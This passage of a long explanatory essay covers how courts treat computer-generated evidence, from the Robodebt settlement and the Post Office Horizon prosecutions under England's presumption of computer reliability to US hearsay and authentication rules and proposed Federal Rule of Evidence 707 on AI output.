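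The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which published its *Report* in 2023, made public thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These documents supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two group members sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the agreement in June 2026.

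About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can either take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028.

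The commission made 57 recommendations, several of them meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. The government counts 56 of the recommendations as proposals for reform and has accepted all of those, at least in principle.

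## The Post Office prosecutions and England's presumption that computers work, 1984 to 2026

The software in Michigan and Australia mostly worked as its designers intended, but Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its British branches from late 1999, often did not. Its bugs could produce cash shortfalls that existed only in the accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted people who ran branches because of such shortfalls. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

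### Section 69 and its repeal

English courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in order when they gave a reading. Parliament reversed this presumption for computers in 1984, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act made a computer-produced document inadmissible in a criminal case unless the party relying on it, usually the prosecution, showed two things: that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault could not have affected the document.

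In practice, section 69 required less than this wording suggests. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1992, the House of Lords (then the highest court) allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's tills. Lord Griffiths thought courts would very rarely need an expert, because someone who knew what a computer was supposed to do could usually testify that it was doing so. Christie (2023) argues in *The Law Commission and section 69* that this ruling destroyed the section's value as a safeguard.

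The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a consultation paper from the official body that advises on reforming English law, provisionally proposed repealing section 69 without a replacement. The commission confirmed the recommendation in 1997. Christie lists five reasons. First, the commission believed that most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data entry, which section 69 did not address. Second, advances in technology were making the section harder to comply with. Third, someone who received a document from another organisation's computer could not vouch for that computer. Fourth, the section applied to a printout but not to an expert who relied on the same machine. Fifth, a court had excluded a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong, although this did not affect the alcohol reading. The House of Lords resolved this last problem by overturning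 the decision in 1997, before Parliament acted.

Several prosecuting bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), wanted section 69 repealed. The Post Office (1995) told the commission that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

It was difficult to vouch for someone else's computer, and debt buyers have the same difficulty with a bank's ledger. The claim that most computer errors are obvious was much weaker. Christie traces it to one sentence in an article by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who was complaining that the rules for computer evidence in civil cases were too lax. Elsewhere in the article, Tapper approved of American rulings that required parties to disclose their programs and data before trial. Even if most errors are obvious, people usually correct those before anyone goes to court, so the errors that reach a trial are more likely to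 be hidden.

Parliament repealed section 69 through the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, and the older presumption has applied to computers since 2000. The presumption is rebuttable, but the party who objects to a computer record must first produce some evidence against it (Marshall, 2020, *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*). If a defendant does so, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working. According to the barrister Stephen Mason, it must prove this to the criminal standard.

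The commission had seen the danger. Mason quotes it asking how realistic it was to expect the defence to find such evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts could ask for very little from a defendant who could not produce more, but the Act did not require them to do so.

### From a shortfall to a criminal charge

Sub-postmasters ran most Post Office branches as independent contractors. Horizon recorded their sales, withdrawals and deliveries of cash, and calculated how much money should be in the branch. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected her to pay the difference.

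Sub-postmasters whose accounts showed a shortfall could pay it or try to dispute it through a helpline. But they had to complete the accounts before they could trade in the next period, so some who could not find the money declared cash they did not have. The Post Office treated this as false accounting even when the sub-postmaster did not know why the cash was short. Its auditors found the gap when they visited and counted the money. The Post Office's own investigators then interviewed the sub-postmaster, and its lawyers decided whether to prosecute. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often in the hope of avoiding prison or a theft charge.

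Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day, but the work was essentially simple arithmetic, according to *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019). It used double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction produces matching entries that cancel out. If a branch sells £10 of stamps, its cash rises by £10 and its stock falls by £10. A mistake in only one of the two entries makes the totals disagree, so a bookkeeper can find it quickly.

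The "receipts and payments mismatch" bug of 2010 broke this pairing. With an invented sum, it worked as follows:

1. A sub-postmaster closing her accounts counts £500 less than Horizon's figure.
2. Horizon offers to move the £500 to a suspense account, which holds a discrepancy until somebody resolves it.
3. She cancels at that point, but in the same session goes on to open a new accounting period.
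4. The program removes the £500 discrepancy from the branch's records without making the matching entry in the suspense account.
5. Her screen now shows a balanced branch, while the Post Office's central system still shows a £500 shortfall for which she is liable.

The sub-postmaster has done nothing improper and, as Christie points out, she cannot detect the error. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, could find affected branches by searching for totals that disagreed. Its staff discussed the bug with Post Office employees in autumn 2010, and the notes of their meeting include a warning that news of it might help branches disputing Horizon's figures in court.

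### Seema Misra's trial

One of those disputes, over Seema Misra's branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, was about to reach a jury. Misra had taken over the branch in June 2005, and in January 2008 auditors found it more than £74,000 short. She admitted false accounting, because she had signed off cash figures she knew were wrong, but denied theft. To prove theft, the Post Office first had to prove that the money had existed, and it relied on Horizon to do so.

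Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could at first only suggest ways Horizon might have failed. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who helped the prosecution, wrote in an email that "without retrieving the logs everybody is speculating", and that nobody had asked Fujitsu for them. Jones (2010), Fujitsu's lawyer, passed on the email in February.

The following month Singh, a Post Office lawyer, requested the branch's transaction logs from December 2006 to December 2007 so that Jenkins could state whether they contained errors (Singh, 2010). In another email that month, according to The Independent, Singh asked for the "shortest span" of logs that would disprove or rebut McLachlan's conclusions. Warwick Tatford, the barrister who prosecuted Misra, later told a public inquiry that Singh's advice had been "disastrous".

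According to Jenkins (2010), the logs contained 431,490 transactions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 1,200 hours. The logs also left out Misra's first year and a half at the branch. More importantly, a transaction log lists what Horizon recorded, so a reader would need to know how a fault behaved to recognise an entry that Horizon had duplicated or lost. Fujitsu kept that information in a separate log of known errors and in its support staff's reports on individual faults.

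In May the defence asked for a large amount of material about Horizon's central system, which McLachlan estimated would take him 42 hours to work through. Tatford (2010) records in *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010* that he refused the request and told the defence to apply to the court. The judge at the 7 May hearing said the 42 hours would be a complete waste of public money, and the defence did not pursue the request. In July Misra's solicitor asked for error logs and access to the system, according to emails published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2010). When the trial opened on 11 October, the defence had not seen Fujitsu's log of known errors.

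The defence needed the material to show that Horizon was not working. The judge's reaction is understandable if one assumes that it was, because the request would then look like an expensive search for nothing. The commission had expected courts to ask very little of defendants in this position, but the court asked more of Misra.

Three days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received an account of the mismatch bug, but they did not give it to the defence. The bug could not have caused Misra's shortfall, because it affected only Horizon Online, which replaced the version she had used. The account would still have helped her, because the prosecutor told the jury that a sub-postmaster would notice a fault in the system, and the sub-postmasters affected by this bug could not see it.

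The jury did hear about one other bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, Scotland. It could stop one terminal from receiving entries made on another, so that staff recorded the same transfer twice. The prosecution said that Misra would have noticed this one as well. The jury convicted her of theft on 21 October 2010, although the judge had reminded them that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. She was pregnant when he sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

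How much the presumption contributed to this result is debatable. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that Tatford used it against Misra. He also reports an observation by another lawyer, Graham Smith, that there is little or no case law outside road traffic cases in which a party explicitly relied on the presumption. The Post Office also called evidence about Horizon from Jenkins. The presumption probably mattered more before the trial, because the Post Office could bring the case without looking for faults in its own system.

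### The civil case and the quashed convictions

The error records were not examined properly until 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, brought a civil lawsuit with outside funding. During the trial about Horizon, the Post Office applied to have the judge, Peter Fraser, removed from the case (High Court, 2019), but the application failed. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the first version, Legacy Horizon, was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch records without the sub-postmaster knowing.

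Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists 29 numbered problems. The summary rules out any effect on branch accounts for at least five of them, and some entries cover several faults, so the total is not a count of bugs that could each create a shortfall. Seventeen entries involve Legacy Horizon, which Misra used. Both sides agreed that the Callendar Square bug had occurred from 2000 to 2006, but Fraser found that its effects continued until 2010, so they overlapped with all of Misra's time at the West Byfleet branch. The overlap shows that somebody should have checked whether the bug affected the branch, but it doesn't prove that it did.

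The Post Office had argued that Horizon was reliable overall. Even if that had been true, it would have been poor evidence against a particular defendant. Suppose that in one year, bugs cause serious false shortfalls at 60 of 12,000 branches and theft causes real shortfalls at another 60. Horizon would be free of serious bugs at 99.5% of branches. But the Post Office would investigate the 120 branches with shortfalls, and at half of those nobody would have stolen anything.

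The Post Office settled the lawsuit for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. The ruling could not overturn criminal convictions, so sub-postmasters had to appeal. In *Hamilton v Post Office*, decided in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults or disclose them, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss. Those 39 defendants had not had fair trials, and the court thought the Post Office should not have prosecuted them. It upheld the other three convictions because the cases had not depended on Horizon.

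Appeals were slow, and many people did not want to face another court. By early 2024 courts had quashed only about 100 convictions. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act covers theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon. It applies to prosecutions by the Post Office and the CPS, and to cases in Northern Ireland. It excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld and prosecutions by the welfare department. Scotland passed its own Act.

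Because nobody had to examine individual cases, the Act probably cleared some people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted this in order to clear the others quickly. They asked people claiming compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence.

### Counting the cases

Accounts of the scandal often give figures of 700, 900 or 1,000, which measure different things. The Post Office itself secured roughly 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Including convictions secured by other prosecutors, such as the CPS and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland, brings the total to more than 900.

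The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted across the United Kingdom. It thought that prosecutors had charged another 50 or 60 people, perhaps more, without winning a conviction. None of these figures is a count of innocent people or of cases in which an expert has identified a bug. For most branches, nobody will ever establish what caused the shortfall.

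The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and compensation. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Legacy Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

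### Capture and the limits of section 69

Before Horizon, some smaller branches used a program called Capture, which staff ran from floppy disks on a computer in the branch. The Post Office introduced it in June 1992 to replace handwritten accounts, according to *Owen, Patricia* from the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts.

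Patricia Owen managed a branch near Canterbury. A jury convicted her of five counts of theft in June 1998, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence. According to Coast FM's *Appeal court delay for first Capture case as Post Office requests extension*, an expert wrote a report on Capture's faults that year, but the jury may never have seen it. Owen died in 2003.

Steve Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, installed Capture in 1996 under pressure from an area manager. The CCRC reports that he soon had unexplained shortfalls of £5,000 to £10,000. Flinders, a journalist at Computer Weekly, reports that the total came to nearly £80,000 and that a court convicted him of theft and false accounting in 1997. Sky News dates the conviction to 1998.

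Section 69 was still in force on either date, which weakens the claim that its repeal caused the Horizon convictions. In 1998 prosecutors had to show that a computer was working, yet the courts still convicted Owen and Marston. A store detective could satisfy that requirement, so it was never going to expose a hidden fault in an accounting program. A person in a responsible position could also certify that the computer was working, and the affidavits in the American foreclosure cases show how little such a signature can mean. Still, section 69 would have made a Horizon prosecutor ask somebody to vouch for the system, and a false or careless answer would have been easier to challenge than no answer.

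The 2024 Act does not cover Capture, so these defendants need the Court of Appeal to overturn their convictions. The CCRC referred Owen's case in October 2025 and Marston's in March 2026, both on the ground that the prosecution was an abuse of process. The Post Office is opposing both appeals, according to Robinson's *Post Office to oppose second Capture scandal case at Court of Appeal* (2026). In *Post Office Objections to Appeals Against Convictions* (2026), the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board presumed that the opposition reflected technical legal advice, but complained that it gave the public "entirely the wrong impression".

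Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing* reports that both sides were to finish filing papers by 2 October 2026. The judge thought a full hearing unlikely before 2027. Owen's widower, who is unwell, had hoped for one in 2026. A third appellant, Gareth Snow, is challenging a conviction that involved another program, APT. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon.

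### Arguments for keeping the presumption

In May 2022 a justice minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. By January 2025 the government had changed its mind, and the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable and how difficult it was to rebut. The consultation closed that April. Almost a year later Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigns for sub-postmasters, complained that the government seemed to have put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category.

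The practical case for the presumption is that computers now produce some of the evidence in many prosecutions, including, the ministry says, those for fraud, rape and driving offences. If Parliament restored section 69 as it stood, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone was working before a jury could read a text message, even if both sides agreed that the defendant had sent it. That would cost money and delay trials, including for rape victims, for very little benefit. The ministry therefore proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports extracted from phones.

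That boundary is hard to draw. Mason objects that forensic tools for extracting data from phones can have bugs too. A breathalyser also calculates its reading, but it is a standard device that officials can test against a known sample, which nobody could do with a branch's accounts.

Defenders of the presumption also argue that it did not cause the scandal. The New Law Journal reports the ministry's view that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. *Hamilton* largely supports this view, because the Post Office had information that it should have given to the defence whatever the law presumed about computers. Requiring a certificate might not have prevented the convictions, since a prosecutor who would hide a bug report might also sign a false certificate.

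But disclosure and the presumption are hard to separate. A judge who presumes that a system works has less reason to order a search of its error logs, as Misra found. The argument also works only if someone in the prosecutor's organisation knows about the fault. If nobody has discovered a bug, there is no document to disclose, and only a test of the system could reveal it. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues compare section 69 with the presumption from a computer scientist's point of view. Christie quotes their statement that they know of no practical instance of perfection in software of any complexity. They treat reliability as an estimate of how often a system fails, and a court cannot get that estimate from a presumption.

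### The clause in the House of Lords

Campaigners tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported an early version of the proposed clause. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved the final version on 10 March 2026. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

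This avoids the main fault of section 69, since prosecutors would not have to prove that undisputed text messages were accurate. But it would protect only defendants who objected, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty because they thought they could not win. It also would not by itself have got Misra the error logs. A judge who thought 42 hours of expert work a waste of money might have decided that she had no reasonable challenge to make. Baroness Kidron, who supported reform, raised this problem in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), asking how a person could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. In 2020, Paul Marshall and others had proposed addressing it through staged disclosure of the system's records.

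Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for sub-postmasters, left a meeting with the minister believing she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. These govern how criminal courts manage cases, and a committee can change them without a new Act. Chakrabarti then withdrew the clause but warned that "the devil will be in the detail" of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors.

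Hansard records that Arbuthnot also read out foreign comparisons from a letter the minister had sent him. He said France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He concluded that all three are more restrictive than England and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

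India's evidence law of 2023 is the closest match to section 69. It requires an electronic record to come with a certificate signed by the person in charge of the computer and by an expert. One of the conditions, worded much like section 69, is that the computer was operating properly. The certificate also includes a hash value, a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed the file. A hash would confirm that a Horizon printout matched Horizon's database, but not that the database was right.

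The comparisons with Germany and France are weaker. Judges in both countries generally evaluate evidence freely, without detailed rules on what they may admit. In France, the requirement that an electronic document be intact comes mainly from civil law, while the criminal code allows proof by any means. Germany's test protocols are best known from speed cameras and similar devices. Once an official institute has approved a type of device, courts normally accept its readings unless the driver gives a specific reason for doubt. This is close to the English presumption, except that somebody has tested the device first. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that drivers can in principle see measurement data that is not in the court file. The German example therefore supports independent testing and access to data more than abolishing the presumption.

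### What has changed since

The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without Chakrabarti's clause, and the presumption still applies. The promised rule does not appear to exist yet. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, amends the existing rules in order and goes from Part 18, on help for witnesses, to Part 24, on trials in magistrates' courts. It therefore leaves unchanged the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, where a rule on computer evidence would fit most naturally.

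A criminal rule would not help someone sued for money. The Post Office also brought civil claims, and Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, Yorkshire, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £26,000. When the Post Office sued him, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In 2007 the High Court found that the shortfall was real and ordered him to pay it. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

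## American evidence rules for machine output, 2008 to 2026

Unlike English law, the federal rules of evidence contain no general presumption that a computer was working. A party that offers a computer's output has to show something about it, but often not much. The rule against hearsay is the one that most often keeps unsworn assertions out of a trial, but American courts generally hold that it does not apply to machine output.

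### Why a machine makes no "statement"

The federal rules limit hearsay to statements and define a statement as a person's assertion. *United States v. Washington*, the impaired-driving case, applied that definition to a laboratory printout. In 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied it to a map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*.

Border agents arrested Lizarraga-Tirado at night in a remote area, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he was still in Mexico when he was arrested. The agents were sure he had crossed the border, and one of them had taken a GPS reading at the spot. At trial, the prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack north of the border, labeled with the agent's coordinates.

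The court reasoned that the satellite image, like a photograph, made no assertion, but that the labeled tack asserted that the coordinates belonged at that point. The tack would have been ordinary hearsay if an agent had placed and labeled it by hand. But the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had generated the original. Because the program rather than a person had made the assertion, the hearsay rule did not apply.

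This follows from the definition and fits the purpose of the rule, since nobody can put Google Earth under oath. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reasons the same way about artificial intelligence. It thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process cannot be cross-examined.

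An opponent can object to a clerk's note of a balance, or insist on questioning the clerk. She can do neither if software worked out the balance, and she does not automatically get another protection instead.

The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that machines can malfunction but said the authentication rules address this. The party offering the output must show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated, and that its input data was accurate. But Lizarraga-Tirado had objected only that the tack was hearsay, so the prosecution did not have to show any of this.

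### Roth's critique

The best-known criticism of this approach is *Machine Testimony* (2017) by Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Roth argues that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, just as human testimony does. A human witness may be lying, may be unclear or may have misjudged what she saw. Roth identifies comparable "black box dangers" in machines, where human or machine errors can make a device's output false by design, unclear or based on faulty analysis.

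All of these problems have appeared in mass claims. Michigan's software reported weekly wages that nobody had earned, because its designers had programmed it to average. Horizon dropped one half of a double entry. A debt buyer's row that gives the balance as a single figure is unclear in Roth's sense, because a reader cannot tell which charges the figure includes.

Roth does not propose to treat machines as hearsay witnesses and exclude their output. The aim is to give judges and juries other ways to test it:

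1. Protocols for designing and operating a machine before it produces any evidence.
2. Disclosure before trial, with access to the machine or its source code so that the opponent can test it.
3. A requirement that the party offering the output show that the machine is reliable.
4. Ways to discredit the output at trial, such as showing that the machine has given inconsistent results, and live testimony from the people who designed or ran it.
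5. Instructions that warn jurors about typical errors, and in some cases a requirement of corroborating evidence.

Testing machine output with different inputs or software can reveal more than questioning a witness. In a New York murder case that ended in an acquittal in 2016, two programs for interpreting mixed DNA samples gave different results for the same sample. A jury shown only one result would have had no reason to suspect that the other program's result was different.

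The woman with the old credit card, though, could not realistically use most of Roth's list. She would need a trial, and probably a lawyer and an expert, to use disclosure or discredit the software. Only the first item could protect her if she did nothing.

### Breath tests and red-light cameras

*State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008, is the closest American courts have come to that first safeguard in a high-volume setting. Twenty drivers charged with drunk driving challenged the state's breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110. The court appointed a retired judge to hear evidence on whether the machine worked. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted disclosing the source code but eventually agreed to let independent software companies examine it, one for the defendants and one for Draeger.

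The review found a programming error. The machine normally took two breath samples but required a third if the first two results were too far apart. In those cases, the program could calculate the final result wrongly. Neither the driver nor the police officer who gave the test could have discovered this from the printout.

The court held that the Alcotest was scientifically reliable on certain conditions. The state had to correct the error and recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year. In each prosecution, the officer who ran the test had to be available to testify about her qualifications and the procedure she followed. The state also had to produce three documents: the latest calibration report, the latest report on replacing the solution used to check the machine, and a certificate of that solution's alcohol content.

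This arrangement suits a machine that a state uses on thousands of people, because the expensive work of reading the code happens only once. Later defendants benefit from that work even if they cannot afford an expert. In each case, the judge then has only a short list of papers to check.

The reliability of those papers depends on the people who sign them. New Jersey prosecutors later accused a police sergeant who calibrated Alcotest machines of skipping a required thermometer check and certifying that he had done it. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the proper thermometer were inadmissible. The ruling affected more than 20,000 breath tests, which the state could identify because its records showed who had calibrated each machine and when.

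California required less for red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). Carmen Goldsmith received a $436 ticket in Inglewood for driving through a red light. The evidence was a short video and several photographs from a camera system run by a private company, Redflex. A strip on each photograph showed the date, time, location and how long the light had been red. A city police investigator explained how the system worked, but nobody from Redflex testified.

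The California Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that the strip was not hearsay because no person had made a statement, and that the investigator's testimony was enough to authenticate the photographs. California law also presumes, unless someone produces contrary evidence, that a printout accurately represents the data or image stored in a computer. The court explained that this presumption establishes only that the printing worked properly, not that the stored information was right. Goldsmith had offered no evidence that the information was wrong.

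The result in *Goldsmith* seems tolerable for a traffic ticket, partly because the photographs show the car and the signal. A driver can see for herself whether the light was red, even if she has to trust the clock. An account balance comes with no such photograph. A court that applied *Goldsmith* to a debt buyer's software would be accepting a description of the system from someone who knows it, which is the easy half of the proof, without anything the defendant could examine for herself.

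### What a certificate proves

In federal courts, the usual rule for authenticating machine output is Rule 901(b)(9), which allows a party to use evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. This is only one of several examples of how to meet the general standard for authentication, which is low, although the example's wording would be a demanding test if read literally.

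Until 2017 a party usually needed a live witness for this, unless the other side agreed to do without one. Two additions to the rules, which took effect that December, allow a written certificate instead:

- Rule 902(13) covers a record that an electronic process or system generated. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hash values, has confirmed the copy.

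In both cases the party must give the opponent written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate, as with a certified business record. The drafters wanted to save the cost of bringing in a technician whom nobody intended to question. That was reasonable, since most disputes about a text message or a web page are not about whether the computer worked.

Under Rule 902(14), a bank could certify that the spreadsheet the debt buyer produced in court is identical to the one the bank sold, even if a balance in it is wrong.

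Rule 902(13) is easier to misread, because the certificate has to address accuracy. According to the drafters' official note, an opponent can still object that the information in a certified spreadsheet is unreliable, because the certificate establishes only that the output came from the computer. The opponent can also still object that the output contains hearsay, so certifying a bank employee's note stored on a computer does not by itself make the note admissible.

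Neither rule requires the signer to disclose known errors or describe how the system was tested. An engineer who believed that Horizon was robust could have signed a certificate under Rule 902(13). The defendant would then have had to find the bugs to contradict it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges apply a stricter test to human experts. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If the expert used software, the judge examines the software too. But a party that offers the same software's output without an expert might need to meet only the lower standard for authentication. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

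Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended releasing a draft for public comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*). The vote was 8 to 1, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee gave the example of a patient in a malpractice case who offers an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed something.

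The published draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if it came from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

In May 2026 the committee settled on a longer version as its preferred draft. This one applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" and sets out the requirements in full. The party offering the evidence must establish that it:

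1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

Ordinarily the party must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give reasonable notice, so that its opponent has a fair chance to respond. The rule does not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without evidence, such as distances on Google Maps.

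The proposed explanatory note to the rule contains several ideas close to Roth's, who has advised on the draft from the beginning. Under the note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable, although validation studies with low error rates can overcome this. The note also states that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough to make such evidence admissible.

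### The comments for and against

The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records that nobody had commented by early November. There were 59 written comments by the deadline and more than 70 in the end. Of the 59, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

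Supporters mostly argued that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by offering machine output without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, shared the supporters' goal but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others raised a similar worry, that the rule would show parties how to use AI without calling an expert. The revised version addresses much of this by normally requiring an expert, though some commenters wanted no exceptions.

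The wording was also unclear, because "machine-generated" could include faxes and emails, and nobody could say with confidence which scientific instruments were simple. The committee therefore narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and dropped the exemption for instruments. It took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. The Justice Department pointed out that it uses a different definition.

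A more basic disagreement was whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said that parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still only an anticipated problem, and that judges could handle it with their existing powers. A witness at the January hearings had searched the case law and found no example of a party trying to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

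Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She discussed Cellebrite, which police use to extract data from phones, as an example. She did not object to using it to copy a phone's contents without an expert. But she argued that if somebody feeds those contents into an AI tool to identify patterns or infer relationships, the result is an opinion. Roth added that a judge could currently admit that kind of analysis through a lay witness without scrutiny under Rule 702.

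Both sides may be right, because searching reported cases is a poor way to find this problem. Judges usually write opinions about evidence only when somebody has objected to it. If a defendant does not realise that software produced a conclusion, or does not know she can object, the court will admit it and leave no ruling for a researcher to find.

### Why the rule stalled

On May 7, 2026, the evidence committee agreed that its changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one yet. It first wanted technology experts and practising lawyers to examine the new draft at its autumn meeting and advise on whether any rule was necessary. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which must approve drafts before publication, met on June 3 and 4. The evidence committee had sent it Rule 707 for information only.

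Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule, in any form, was then more than three years from taking effect. That fits the usual timetable. Judge Jesse Furman, the evidence committee's chair, said that even a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect until December 2028, so one published a year later would presumably take until December 2029. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will have replaced their current models several times by then, so a rule that depends on a definition of AI could be out of date by the time it takes effect. That is a reasonable argument for writing the rule in general terms, and also an argument for not waiting until every technical question is answered.

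The autumn meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, describes the planned symposium in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as an inquiry into whether the AI drafts are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee that approves drafts next meets on January 5, 2027.

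In the meantime, judges are deciding these questions case by case. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders on AI.

### The deepfake proposal

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence fabricated with generative AI. Under this draft, a party who alleges fabrication must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. If that party does so, the other side must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The draft covers documents as well as video and audio, so it could apply to an invented card statement or a fake photograph of a process server at the door.

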